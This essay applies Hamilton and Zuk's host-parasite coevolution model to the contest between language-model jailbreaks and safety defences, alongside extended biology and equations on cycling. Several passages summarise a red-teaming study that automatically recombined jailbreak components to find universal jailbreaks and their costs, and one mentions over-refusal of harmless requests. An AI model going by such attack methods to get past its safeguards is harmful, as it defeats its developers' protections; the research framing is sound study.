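# Hamilton and Zuk's host-parasite model and the contest between jailbreak attacks and safety defences

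## Parasites, jailbreaks and three meanings of stable equilibrium

In host-parasite coevolution, a host species and its parasites keep evolving in response to each other. In 1982 the biologists W. D. Hamilton and Marlene Zuk proposed, in a paper about birds, that this process can run in cycles that need never settle. A similar contest now exists over AI language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers keep finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained or built it to withhold. Jailbreaks come in many kinds, and new ones keep working. Host-parasite cycles might explain why, but no published work appears to have applied the 1982 equations to this question. The comparison is therefore an argument that still needs testing, and much of it depends on what "settle" means.

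### Water fleas and a bacterium

The bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa* lives as a parasite in the water flea *Daphnia magna*, a small freshwater crustacean that serves as its host. Ameline, Bourgeois and colleagues (2020), in *A Two-Locus System with Strong Epistasis Underlies Rapid Parasite-Mediated Evolution*, followed one wild population through the summers of 2014 and 2015. An epidemic starts there each May and infects 70 to 95% of the animals at its peak. An infected flea loses 80 to 90% of the offspring it would still have had, dies after six to ten weeks, and releases millions of spores.

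The fleas differ in how easily they catch it. An animal's genotype is the set of gene variants it carries, and in this population two regions of the genome largely determine whether spores of a given strain can attach to the gut wall. If the spores cannot attach, the animal is resistant to that strain. Resistance clearly raised fitness, which in biology means how much an individual contributes to the next generation by reproducing. When the team exposed fleas to spores from the early part of an epidemic, animals susceptible to a local strain named P20 caught the infection far more often than resistant ones. Infected susceptible animals also produced fewer clutches of eggs before the parasite castrated them, an average of 1.83 against 2.53 for infected resistant animals. In the wild population, the share of P20-resistant fleas rose soon after each epidemic began.

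The evidence so far shows evolution only in the host. *Coevolutionary theory of hosts and parasites* (Buckingham and Ashby, 2022) describes coevolution as also requiring counter-adaptation by the parasite. There is a hint of this in the same population. In 2011, P20 made up about half of the parasites in infected fleas at the start of the epidemic, but it vanished from the samples before the end as other parasite genotypes took over. Resistant hosts could have caused this decline, but the parasite and host counts come from different years, so they are consistent with that explanation without proving it.

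If parasites do best on whichever host type is common, a rare host type has an advantage because it is rare. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. The rare type then multiplies, becomes common and attracts parasites of its own, so it loses the advantage. Most of what follows depends on whether jailbreaks are subject to anything similar.

### How a model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. That leaves it about as ready to continue a dangerous request as a harmless one. Refusal training comes afterwards. In outline, the developer collects harmful requests, pairs them with replies that decline, and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until such replies become likely. The developer may also have people or other models score several candidate replies, then adjust the weights to favour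 those that score well. The training also includes harmless requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals would learn to refuse everything. Even so, the model still declines some harmless requests. This is called over-refusal, and it is the main drawback of a stricter defence.

This procedure changes how the model tends to respond to the examples the developer thought to include and to inputs similar enough to them, but it does not install a rule that the model looks up. A jailbreak is an input on which that tendency fails.

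Developers therefore put other layers of defence around the model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists input and output filters, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Even if an attacker gets the model to comply, the output filter can still block the answer. From the outside, the layers act as one defence, and an attack has to get past all of them.

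Safety defences vary a great deal in how well they hold up. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote a toolkit that recombined them automatically, and ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models. It called a jailbreak universal when one reusable attack worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. It found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks against the two weakest models, and for one of them, Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain. It found no universal jailbreak against the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These costs assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, an expert who could learn from what worked found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

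One round of testing can show that a limited stock of parts yields hundreds of working attacks, but not whether that variety will last. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) argues that most work on the robustness of language models has this limitation, because running a fixed set of jailbreaks against a fixed model finds real weaknesses but describes only that attacker and defender at one moment. Finding out whether the contest has settled requires a series of tests over time.

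### Three things "stable" can mean

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a week on one model and use two kinds of jailbreak, A and B. The numbers are invented.

| Weeks | Attempts that use A, week by week | Successes out of 100, week by week | Averages over the four weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–4 | 80, 50, 20, 50 | 29, 20, 11, 20 | 50 and 20 |
| 5–8 | 80, 50, 20, 50 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 50 and 20 |
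| 9–12 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 50 and 20 |

In weeks 9 to 12 the mix of types has stopped changing. This is what biologists usually have in mind when they write "stable equilibrium". Buckingham and Ashby distinguish stable monomorphism, where a single type prevails, from stable polymorphism, where two or more types coexist at steady frequencies; the invented attackers have reached the second. (Strictly, "stable" also requires that the mix return to 50 after a small push, which four quiet weeks cannot show.)

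In weeks 5 to 8 the mix keeps changing, but the rate of successful attack stays level. Two situations could produce this pattern, and the success rate alone does not distinguish them. In the first, A and B each work one time in five against a defence that nobody changes, and the mix shifts only because attackers' preferences do. In the second, the developer works hard to block whichever kind is popular while attackers improve that same kind, and the two efforts happen to cancel out.

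In weeks 1 to 4 both columns change. In these weeks A works 35 times in 100 and B only 5, so successes rise and fall with A's popularity. Only the long-run average settles. If the four-week pattern repeated indefinitely, the running average of successes would be 21.8 after five weeks and 20.2 after 41, and would keep approaching 20. The weekly count would still reach 29 every fourth week, so a developer who had prepared for the average would face nine more successful attacks than planned in each of those weeks.

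The last column is the same in every row. Anyone who published only four-week averages would report three months in which nothing happened.

Host-parasite theory runs into the same distinction. Seger and Hamilton, in *Parasites and Sex*, describe a model with two host types and two parasite types, in which each parasite type does best on the host type that bears its own number. Write *h* for the share of hosts that are type 1 and *p* for the share of parasites that are type 1. Hosts and parasites meet at random, so the share of meetings in which a parasite lands on its preferred host is

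*hp* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*).

At an even split, *h* = *p* = ½, this comes to one half and nothing pushes either population away, so the point is an equilibrium, but it is unstable. If type 1 hosts become slightly too common, type 1 parasites spread and depress them. Type 2 hosts then take their place, type 2 parasites follow, and the two populations keep cycling. A type that was common a while ago does badly now, and Seger and Hamilton describe the current position of each species as a "memory" of the other's recent history.

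If *h* = ½ + *x* and *p* = ½ + *y*, the expression above for the success rate becomes ½ + 2*xy*. When hosts and parasites are both 80% type 1, parasites land on their preferred host 68% of the time. When the hosts have swung to 20% and the parasites are still at 80%, the figure is 32%. Over a symmetrical loop, the positive and negative values of *xy* cancel and the average is one half. The mix and the success rate therefore keep changing while the average stays constant, as in weeks 1 to 4. This pattern assumes that the loop neither widens nor shrinks. In the version of the model that advances one generation at a time, without mutation or migration, the loops widen until one type or the other all but disappears, which puts the variety at risk too.

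### Van Valen's Red Queen and Hamilton's parasites

People who compare jailbreaks to evolution often use the term "Red Queen", which has two easily confused meanings. The older one comes from the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen, who found in the fossil record that the members of a given group seemed to die out at a constant rate, however long they had already existed (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). A starting set of *N*₀ species would shrink as *N*₀e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the constant extinction rate. This is surprising because, if evolution improves species, older lineages should be less likely to go extinct.

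Van Valen's explanation was that a species' environment may consist mostly of other species, which are improving as well. A gain for one is a loss for its neighbours, so all of them have to keep evolving just to hold their position, like the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. The fossil law itself is in some doubt. Researchers at the University of Zurich modelled data from 20,000 fossils and rejected it for sharks and rays, Nautilus reported. But the idea that species keep forcing each other to evolve does not depend on the extinction curves, and Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Running with the Red Queen*, judge it hugely influential despite the doubts about the law. The process it describes resembles weeks 5 to 8 of the invented series, with constant change and a level result.

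Hamilton also wanted to use parasites to explain sex. An all-female line produces no sons, so it can grow twice as fast as a sexual one and should outcompete it. Hamilton (1980), in *Sex versus non-sex versus parasite*, proposed that short-lived, fast-evolving parasites could be a general enough pressure to offset this disadvantage, because sex reshuffles genes and keeps producing hosts that the current parasites are not adapted to. Hamilton, Axelrod and Tanese (1990), in *Sexual reproduction as an adaptation to resist parasites*, wrote that defences against parasites are in "constant obsolescence", so a host species needs to preserve an array of genotypes rather than the single ideal that older theories had assumed.

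Van Valen's version deals with species dying out over millions of years, whereas Hamilton's seeks to explain genetic variety within one population, as genotypes become more or less common. Hamilton's version also requires the parasites to be specific, doing well on some host genotypes and badly on others, because otherwise a rare genotype would have no advantage.

Coevolution can continue indefinitely without preserving variety within a population. Brockhurst and colleagues sort Red Queen dynamics into three modes. In fluctuating selection, old types rise and fall in turn, and the population stays diverse. In an arms race, each side tries to exceed the other along a single scale, such as the strength of a toxin and of the resistance to it, and each improvement spreads through the population and replaces earlier types. In a chase, victims evolve novel forms in any of many directions and exploiters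 follow. A chase also proceeds by such sweeps, which reduce variety within a population even as separate populations diverge. All three modes can keep both sides evolving indefinitely, at least in theory, though an arms race can do so only if the burden of stronger traits periodically forces both sides to back down. Hamilton needed fluctuating selection because it is the only mode that keeps old types in the population, where they can become useful again.

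### The question for jailbreaks

At first sight, the parasite account does not predict lasting variety in the attacks on a fixed defence, one that stays the same while attackers keep trying. Variety lasts in Hamilton's account because hosts and parasites both keep changing, and a type that becomes common provokes a response that harms it. A fixed defence does not respond, so an attack that works on it today will work next month, however many people use it. If attacks stay varied anyway, there is probably another cause. One possible cause, suggested by FAR.AI's hundreds of jailbreaks, is that a weak defence has many holes and attackers have no reason to choose the same one.

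Attackers may study a defence and alter their attacks to suit it, producing adaptive attacks. The developer may then change the defence after seeing an attack, producing a patched defence. This corresponds, at least in form, to the host's half of the loop, but it isn't enough to produce Hamilton's cycle. Old parasite types return because hosts lose the resistance that once suppressed them, whereas developers usually intend their fixes to be permanent.

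## Hamilton and Zuk's model and its test on birds

In many species a female chooses among males who will give her nothing but sperm, so any benefit from being choosy must come from the genes her offspring inherit. But this kind of choice should eventually eliminate itself. If females prefer males with some good gene, after enough generations nearly every male will have it, and a female who still spends time comparing males will get no better offspring than one who mates with the first male she meets. Yet female choice persists, as do males' long tails and bright feathers.

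In *Heritable true fitness and bright birds*, Hamilton and Zuk (1982) proposed that the good genes never finish spreading because parasites keep changing which genes are good. Zuk was then a new graduate student in Hamilton's seminar at the University of Michigan. In an interview with Sridhar (2020), published as *Revisiting Hamilton and Zuk 1982*, Zuk recalled that she wrote the paper's explanation of the cycle and Hamilton wrote a passage comparing a choosy female to a physician examining a patient.

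### Two host types and two parasite types

The model needs only two inherited types of host, H and h, and two of parasite, P and p. Each parasite type infects only the host type it matches, so P infects H and p infects h. H hosts therefore resist p, and h hosts resist P. Biologists now call this kind of infection rule a matching-alleles model. Which host type does better depends on which parasite is common.

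| Stage | Common host | Common parasite | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | H | p | H hosts resist most of what they meet, but the few P parasites find hosts everywhere and multiply |
| 2 | H | P | H hosts fall sick, while h hosts resist P and multiply |
| 3 | h | P | h hosts resist most of what they meet, but the few p parasites find hosts everywhere and multiply |
| 4 | h | p | h hosts fall sick, while H hosts resist p and multiply, which leads back to stage 1 |

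A female does best with an H mate in stages 4 and 1 and with an h mate in stages 2 and 3. Negative frequency-dependent selection keeps either type from permanently replacing the other, so females always have both types to choose between.

As in Seger and Hamilton's model, the four types could also coexist in fixed proportions. Hamilton and Zuk thought this equilibrium "unlikely to be stable", but even if it is unstable, whether the populations keep cycling depends on the details of the model. Engelstadter (2015) found that when a single gene determines resistance in hosts with two copies of each gene, only a few versions of the matching-alleles model cycle indefinitely.

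### How long a cycle has to last

Choosing a healthy mate is worthwhile only if the father's type is still a good one when his offspring grow up, which cycling alone does not guarantee. Hamilton and Zuk therefore looked at the correlation in fitness between parent and offspring. They put its upper limit at 0.5, since an offspring gets only half its genes from each parent, and noted that it turns negative if a full cycle takes just two generations.

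A rough count shows why. Let a cycle take *T* generations. The advantage passes from one host type to the other twice per cycle, so in 2 of every *T* steps from parent to offspring, the type that served the parent well serves the offspring badly. Take the correlation as −½ in those steps and +½ in the others. The average is then

½ × (*T* − 4)/*T*.

For a cycle of two generations this comes to −0.5, because the healthiest father carries the type that will do worst in his offspring. A female would do better to pick a sick one. The value is +0.3 for a cycle of ten generations and +0.45 for a cycle of forty. Choosing mates for good genes therefore needs slow cycles, in which hosts and parasites take many generations to gain the advantage over each other.

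In the 1982 model, each cycle ends with the same two host types and the same parasite types it began with, and nothing in the model creates a new type. If the model applies to jailbreaks at all, it could explain why an old kind of attack starts working again after a period of failure, but not where a new kind comes from.

### Sex as a way of keeping old genes

Hamilton's earlier explanation of sex also relied on such cycles. In his 1980 models, each host type's fitness depended on how common it was. When this dependence was strong enough, the models cycled, and in some cycles a sexual species had a higher geometric mean fitness than any all-female competitor or any mixture of such competitors.

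The geometric mean matters because populations grow by multiplication. In an invented example, an all-female line of a single type multiplies by 1.9 in good generations and 0.1 in bad ones, and the two alternate. The ordinary average is 1, but after two generations the line is down to 19% of its original size, a geometric mean of about 0.44 per generation. A sexual species that always held both types in equal numbers would multiply by 1 every generation, but producing males would halve this to 0.5. It would still shrink more slowly than the all-female line and outcompete it. With milder swings, 1.8 and 0.2, the all-female line's geometric mean would be 0.6, and it would outcompete the sexual species.

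So sex was advantageous only with violent swings, whereas choosing a healthy mate helps only if the father's advantage lasts. Zuk told Sridhar that this had puzzled her at the time, because the parasites that might maintain sex are not the kind that should drive mate choice. Relying on violent swings also weakened the theory of sex. The two-gene version failed when May and Anderson applied more realistic values to it in 1983.

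In that version, though, a contest could look quiet while it continued. The population size and the frequency of each gene could stay constant while only the combinations of genes cycled. For example, half the hosts could always carry A and half a, and likewise for B and b, while 80% of hosts were AB or ab at one time and 80% were Ab or aB at another. Anyone counting the genes one at a time would see no change.

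In 1990 Hamilton, Axelrod and Tanese replaced the two-gene model with a simulation that had more genes and gentler selection. It had 200 hosts, some sexual and some all-female, with life histories loosely based on early humans, and from 2 to 12 species of parasite. Hosts and parasites carried strings of 0s and 1s. Each year every host picked up one parasite of each species, and the parasite scored a point for each digit that matched the section of the host's string that defended against it. A parasite with the string 01111 scored 3 out of 5 against a host section of 00110. The 14 hosts that the parasites matched best died, and parasites that matched their hosts better left more young.

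Sex did better as the number of resistance genes rose, and with enough of them it nearly always won, even though sexual parents passed on their genes at half the rate. Hamilton and colleagues' explanation was that sexual populations store genes that are not currently useful. When a clone dies out, its combination of genes is lost, and only a chance mutation can restore it. In a sexual population, the genes from a failed combination survive in other hosts, alongside genes that are doing well, and mating can reassemble the old combination once the parasites have adapted to other combinations. In one run of 7,000 generations, the team switched off mutation in the resistance genes, so no lost variant could return, and the population still kept every variant.

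In the 1982 model two types take turns, whereas here the population keeps many genes that are useless now but may be needed later. Both models work with existing genes. Storing genes helps only where good new variants are rare: when the team raised the hosts' mutation rate, clones could recover lost types, and sex lost some of its advantage. The researchers argued that working new defence molecules are rare in nature, and pointed to human blood groups and other variants, probably connected with disease resistance, that have lasted for many millions of years. Jailbreaks may well differ, because an attacker who can develop a new universal jailbreak as cheaply as FAR.AI did against Grok 4.5 has little need to save old ones.

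Researchers still dispute whether parasites explain sex. Agrawal (2006), in *Similarity Selection and the Evolution of Sex*, noted that influential later models found parasites selecting against sex more often than expected, but added that those models assume hosts encounter parasites entirely at random. If offspring are even slightly more likely than chance to meet their mother's parasites, resembling her becomes a disadvantage, which favours sex much more strongly. *Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites* provides some experimental support. In an animal that can reproduce sexually or asexually, sexual offspring resisted a sterilising parasite considerably better than asexual offspring of the same parents. The parasites had coevolved with the parents' generation for just one year.

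### Bright birds and blood parasites

To test the 1982 idea, Hamilton and Zuk needed a prediction they could check against existing records. They reasoned that females gain most from choosing resistant males in species where parasites do a lot of damage, so species with more parasites should have evolved showier males. Within a species, however, the showiest males should have the fewest parasites, because they should be the ones that have best resisted infection.

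For years, ornithologists had been catching and ringing birds and checking a drop of their blood for parasites. Hamilton and Zuk combined seven of these surveys, which covered 7,649 birds from 109 species of North American passerines (the order that includes sparrows, thrushes and warblers) and six blood diseases, five caused by single-celled parasites and one by a worm. Zuk scored the brightness of each species from 1 to 6 before she knew how often it was infected. A friend who was a keen birder ranked the songs, also without knowing the infection rates. The study relied entirely on library books and needed no funding.

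Species with more infection tended to be showier, though the association was weak but statistically significant overall. The survey from Cape Cod gave no significant result, and the results for one parasite, *Toxoplasma*, were negative. Hamilton and Zuk also admitted that they had no direct evidence of the cycles. Their data compared species at one time, so they could not show resistance rising and falling within any one species.

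Zuk told Sridhar that traditional parasitologists "pretty much hated" the paper, whereas evolutionary biologists were more willing to take it seriously, partly because of who Hamilton was.

### The retests

Andrew Read's 1987 retest supported the hypothesis. Related species resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so if a colourful, heavily infected ancestor had forty descendant species, they should count as one coincidence. Read allowed for this and still found the association between infection and male brightness. He also found it in European passerines after accounting for differences in behaviour and ecology.

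Two years later, Read himself questioned the earlier conclusions after repeating the analysis with brightness scores from independent observers (Read and Harvey, 1989, *Reassessment of comparative evidence for Hamilton and Zuk theory*). Blind scoring had kept Zuk from favouring the hypothesis, but other people might still have scored the same birds differently. When six ornithologists separately ranked 19 species for a later study, their rankings of the Carolina wren differed by up to eight places, because some noticed its reddish back and orange-buff underparts and others saw a brown bird.

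In 1990, Read and Weary's *Sexual selection and the evolution of bird song* found that shared ancestry had confounded the association between parasites and elaborate song. Zuk's *Parasites and bright birds* (1991) used a larger sample, 526 species of tropical American birds. It also predicted that the association would be stronger in birds that don't migrate, because migrants meet different parasites in their winter and summer homes and so have less chance to coevolve with any of them.

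A showy bird might also have more parasites simply because of where it lives. Garvin and Remsen (1997), in *An alternative hypothesis for heavier parasite loads of brightly colored birds*, examined blood from 935 birds of those 19 species in Louisiana. The biting flies that carry many of these parasites are most common in the middle of the tree canopy, and chicks in the nest have few feathers to protect them. Infection correlated more strongly with nest height (0.77) than with brightness (0.45), and when the researchers controlled for nest height, the association with brightness was no longer statistically significant. The tufted titmouse and the red-eyed vireo are dull but nest high up, and both were heavily infected. Among the forest warblers of eastern North America, all 11 species that nest more than three metres up are bright. That would be enough to produce a link between colour and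 parasites even if females did not choose mates for resistance. However, the study is small, with only 19 species, and the researchers could not properly correct for ancestry.

Much more data was available by 2012, when Garamszegi and Møller returned to the question in *The interspecific relationship between prevalence of blood parasites and sexual traits*. They assembled infection records for 3,542 bird species, though only 467 of these also had usable colour data and 189 had song data. They used colour measurements that reflect what birds can see, including ultraviolet, instead of a person's impression of brightness. The measurements showed how much males differ from females, which is only a rough guide to how showy the males are.

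They found almost no link between plumage and parasites. In the microscope data, which made up most of the records, the correlations with four kinds of parasite ranged from −0.09 to +0.08. For song, some correlations were positive and others negative. When colour and song were combined, species with any infection were very slightly showier than species with none. The average correlation was 0.05, which accounts for about 0.25 per cent of the variation. Among infected species, those with more infection were slightly less showy, though the true average correlation could easily be zero. Garamszegi and Møller read these results as some support for the hypothesis, but the support is weak at best, because Hamilton and Zuk expected showiness to keep increasing with infection.

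Researchers have tested the prediction within species far more often. In 1997, Robert Poulin and W. J. Hamilton (a different Hamilton) published an early meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. The largest so far, *Ornaments indicate parasite load only if they are dynamic* (Dougherty, Rovenolt and colleagues, 2023), combined 424 correlations from 142 studies of 83 species, from insects to mammals. Animals with more parasites tended to have poorer ornaments, as predicted, but the average correlation was only −0.084, weaker than the earlier, smaller meta-analyses had found. About a third of the individual correlations were in the opposite direction.

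Within that average, the association was clear for ornaments that can change within a breeding season, such as skin colour and courtship behaviour, but not for fixed ones, such as a cockerel's comb. It was also clear only for parasites that can pass between partners during mating. This suggests that females have a simpler reason to avoid sick-looking males, since they might catch their parasites. A female would benefit from avoiding infection even if resistance were not inherited, and no cycle of genes would be needed to keep her choosy. Dougherty and colleagues do not rule out genetic benefits, since changeable ornaments also seemed to reflect parasites that do not spread through mating. The ornaments that Hamilton and Zuk had in mind for choice within a species were mostly changeable, so the lack of a clear association for fixed ornaments does not count against their model.

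### What plumage can show about cycles

Even if the plumage prediction failed completely, that would not refute the cycles, because the prediction also depends on other assumptions. Hillgarth (1990), in *Parasites and female choice in the ring-necked pheasant*, set out some of them: the parasites must harm their hosts, susceptibility must be heritable, display must depend on the male's condition, and females must prefer the displays that best reveal susceptibility. The last two have nothing to do with whether parasites and resistance cycle. In a species of drab birds whose females choose males by the quality of their territory, H and h could keep replacing each other without affecting plumage. Parasites also change which individuals survive in animals without plumage, such as water fleas.

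The surveys could also mismeasure infection. They sample blood only from birds caught alive, so they mostly record long-lasting infections in survivors and miss the birds that parasites killed. Garamszegi and Møller also found that infection rates varied greatly between samples of the same species, which would make real differences between species harder to detect.

A successful test would have proved just as little. Atkinson (1991), in *Sexual showiness and parasite load*, showed that the same predictions follow if something other than parasites, such as a changing climate, keeps altering which genes are best. In that case, parasites only exaggerate existing differences in vigour. Atkinson also discussed suggestions that a negative correlation across species would be compatible with Hamilton and Zuk's mechanism. If so, the bird comparison could hardly have counted against the theory, whatever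 its result.

The retests therefore remove most of the support that the 1982 bird data seemed to give and leave the cycles themselves untested. Zuk has maintained that the main conclusions hold "more or less", while accepting that parasites alone were never going to explain all the variation in display. Balenger and Zuk (2014), in *Testing the Hamilton-Zuk hypothesis*, also concede that the full process had proved extremely difficult to demonstrate over three decades of work. They were most excited by the prospect of using genome sequencing to follow inherited variants in hosts and parasites from one generation to the next, which would look for the cycles directly.

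## When the cycle keeps running and when it stops

The four stages of Hamilton and Zuk's cycle give the direction in which each population moves but not how far it moves. If each swing is slightly smaller than the last, the populations eventually stop changing, and if each is slightly larger, one of the types eventually dies out. In the equations for the two-type model, whether the swings grow depends on a detail of timing that the verbal account doesn't specify.

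### The model in equations

Let *x* be the share of hosts that are type H and *y* the share of parasites that are type P. Each host meets one parasite at random. A host that catches an infection loses a fraction *s* of its fitness, and a parasite that lands on a host it cannot infect loses a fraction *t*. Since P infects only H, and p infects only h, the average fitnesses are:

| Type | Average fitness |
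| --- | --- |
| H hosts | 1 − *sy* |
| h hosts | 1 − *s*(1 − *y*) |
| P parasites | 1 − *t*(1 − *x*) |
| p parasites | 1 − *tx* |

To get from one generation to the next, multiply the odds of each type by its fitness relative to its rival's. With a prime marking the new generation,

*x*′/(1 − *x*′) = *x*/(1 − *x*) × (1 − *sy*)/(1 − *s*(1 − *y*))

*y*′/(1 − *y*′) = *y*/(1 − *y*) × (1 − *t*(1 − *x*))/(1 − *tx*).

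Suppose *s* and *t* are both 0.5, 60% of hosts are H, and the parasites are evenly split. Both host types then have a fitness of 0.75, so the share of H hosts stays at 60%. P parasites have a fitness of 0.8 and p parasites 0.7, because more hosts suit P, and the share of P rises from 50% to 53.3%. H hosts then have slightly lower fitness than h hosts, and their share falls to 58.9% in the following generation.

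The hosts stop changing only when their two types are equally fit, which requires *y* = ½. The parasites stop changing only when *x* = ½. So the even split is the only resting point at which all four types are present. Each population stays there because the other is evenly split, and nothing in its own make-up pulls it back if it moves away.

### Why timing decides the outcome

Write *u* = *x* − ½ and *v* = *y* − ½ for the distances from the even split. When these are small, the logarithm of the host odds is about 4*u*, and the logarithm of the host fitness ratio is about −4*sv*/(2 − *s*). Treating the parasites the same way and dividing by 4 gives

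*u*′ = *u* − *av* and *v*′ = *v* + *bu*, where *a* = *s*/(2 − *s*) and *b* = *t*/(2 − *t*).

Here both populations update together, each responding to the other's old state. Squaring and adding, with weights that make the cross terms cancel, gives

*b*(*u*′)² + *a*(*v*′)² = (1 + *ab*)(*bu*² + *av*²).

The distance from the centre, measured this way, therefore grows by a factor of √(1 + *ab*) every generation. For *s* = *t* = 0.5, *a* and *b* are both one third and the factor is about 1.054. The populations also move 18.4 degrees around the centre each generation, so a full cycle takes about 19.5 generations, during which the swings become 2.8 times as wide.

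When *a* = *b*, the cycle grows because each generation's change is at right angles to the line from the centre to the current position. A straight step in that direction always ends a little further from the centre. Some pairs of learning algorithms spiral outwards for the same reason when both update at the same time.

Now let the two sides update in turn. The hosts change first, and the parasites respond to the hosts' new state, so *v*′ = *v* + *bu*′. In this version the quantity

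*bu*² + *av*² − *abuv*

is the same after each generation as before it. The populations stay on one ellipse, and to a first approximation the swings neither grow nor shrink. The cycle takes about 18.8 generations.

The full equations, without the approximation for small distances, give these shares when *s* = *t* = 0.5:

| Generation | H hosts, updating together | P parasites, updating together | H hosts, updating in turn | P parasites, updating in turn |
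| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 62.8% | 50.8% | 60.1% |
| 10 | 33.7% | 49.5% | 39.9% | 48.2% |
| 15 | 50.5% | 29.5% | 51.0% | 40.2% |
| 20 | 75.2% | 49.7% | 60.0% | 53.5% |

When the populations update at the same time, the share of H hosts peaks at 60%, then at 75% in generation 21 and 94% in generation 43. When they update in turn, the share is back at 60% in generation 19.

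Many species have no distinct generations at all, and for them continuous time is the more natural choice. The shares then change at the rates

d*x*/d*t* = *sx*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*y*) and d*y*/d*t* = *ty*(1 − *y*)(2*x* − 1),

where the *t* under each d stands for time and the *t* on the right is still the parasites' loss. Along any path these equations allow, the product

[*x*(1 − *x*)]^*t* × [*y*(1 − *y*)]^*s*

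never changes. Its logarithm changes at the rate *st*(1 − 2*x*)(1 − 2*y*) + *st*(1 − 2*y*)(2*x* − 1), and the two terms cancel. Each value of the product corresponds to one closed loop around the centre, so the populations repeat the same cycle for ever. MacPherson and Otto (2018), in *Joint coevolutionary–epidemiological models dampen Red Queen cycles and alter conditions for epidemics*, describe such cycles as neutrally stable. The starting shares alone fix the width of the loop, and a population that something pushes onto a different loop stays on the new one.

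The same biological assumptions can therefore produce either a spiral that widens until a type is lost or a loop that nothing restores after a disturbance. The difference is smaller when selection is weaker. With *s* = *t* = 0.05, a cycle in the version where host and parasite update together takes about 245 generations and widens by only 8%.

Kouyos, Salathé and Bonhoeffer (2007), in *The Red Queen and the persistence of linkage-disequilibrium oscillations*, made a similar comparison in a model with two resistance genes. They tracked how far some combinations of genes outnumbered others, which must keep fluctuating for parasites to give sex a lasting advantage. When hosts and parasites updated together, the fluctuations lasted unless selection was weak (below about 0.4). When hosts responded only after five parasite generations, the fluctuations died away over wide ranges of selection, mutation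 and recombination, and the continuous version of the model behaved similarly. A mutation rate of one in 100,000 per gene, together with the reshuffling of genes by sex, was enough to make them fade. Earlier studies had not reported this fading, but they had used the version in which both sides update together, mostly with strong selection on the parasites.

The right timing depends on the species. Updating in turn suits a parasite that is scarce at the start of each host generation and does damage only after several generations of its own. Kouyos and colleagues thought it debatable which of the two discrete versions was more plausible. But the cycle also faded in continuous time, and they took this as a sign that the fading was not an artefact of updating in turn.

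### What damps the cycle

In the equations above, the fitness of H hosts depends on how common P parasites are, not on how common H hosts are. Being common therefore harms H only after P has multiplied, and this delay makes the populations overshoot. With direct frequency dependence, a type's fitness also falls directly as the type becomes common, so the correction is immediate. This could happen if hosts of the same type compete for the same food.

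We can test how much of this effect the cycle can survive by subtracting a further *cx* from the fitness of H hosts and *c*(1 − *x*) from the fitness of h hosts. If the two sides update in turn, or in continuous time, any positive *c* makes small swings shrink. If they update together, *c* must exceed *st*/(2 − *t*), or one sixth when *s* = *t* = 0.5, to overcome the overshoot. With *c* = 0.2, the swings shrink by about 1.3% a generation and halve roughly every 53 generations. The cycle eventually dies out, but variety remains because both types persist in equal numbers.

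*Host-parasite coevolution in populations of constant and variable size* credits Aurélien Tellier with showing that direct frequency dependence is the general condition for stability in a simple gene-for-gene model, where some parasites can infect all the hosts that others can, plus additional ones. In *Spatial heterogeneity, frequency-dependent selection and polymorphism in host-parasite interactions*, Tellier and Brown (2011) found that migration between two populations in different environments can itself create direct frequency dependence and so preserve variety.

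Epidemics are a second source of damping. The basic equations assume that hosts meet parasites at a constant rate, but in an outbreak the number of infected hosts rises and falls, and survivors may be immune for a while. MacPherson and Otto added these features to the two-type model by letting hosts be susceptible, infected or recovered. Recovered hosts were temporarily immune to both parasites, and each parasite could also infect the host type it was not matched to, at a lower rate.

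The cycles in the mix of types disappeared. The researchers checked one million random combinations of settings. Whenever there was some cross-infection, either everything came to rest with the types evenly split, or epidemics kept recurring while each type stayed at one half. In the second case, someone who counted only infections would think the contest had never settled, even though the mix of types had. The epidemics don't change the mix because cross-infection carries each outbreak from one host type to the other, so both types suffer at the same time and neither gains on the other.

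More surprisingly, the cycles also faded when the disease stayed at a constant level, conditions that closely resemble the original equations. MacPherson and Otto suggested that neutral cycles are fragile. They therefore added an immature stage during which parasites cannot spread, which produced a cycle that populations return to after a disturbance. In the cases they tried, epidemics damped this cycle too.

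MacPherson and Otto found that cycles can last if each parasite can infect only its own host type, because recurring epidemics in the two host types can then fall out of step. A 1996 model by Morand and colleagues, based on snails whose parasites castrate them, also produced lasting cycles. MacPherson and Otto then explored models between that one and their own. Sexual reproduction and discrete time steps widened the range of settings that gave cycles, but every case needed parasites that killed or castrated their hosts at high rates.

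### Chance losses and new mutations

All these equations assume infinitely large populations, so a type can become extremely rare and still recover. Real populations are finite. When H hosts reach 94% in the version that updates together, a population of 50 hosts contains only three of type h, and chance could eliminate them. The cycle would then stop permanently, because the parasites that infect h would have no hosts left.

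Schenk, Schulenburg and Traulsen (2020), in *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift*, measured how soon this happens by simulating individual births and deaths in several versions of the two-type model. They ran each setting 1,000 times and recorded the time until any type disappeared. Types disappeared sooner when the total number of hosts and parasites could change than when it was held constant, because a fall in numbers leaves the rare type with very few members. Gokhale, Papkou and colleagues (2013), in *Lotka–Volterra dynamics kills the Red Queen*, had similarly concluded that the cycles quickly collapse once population sizes fluctuate and chance plays a part.

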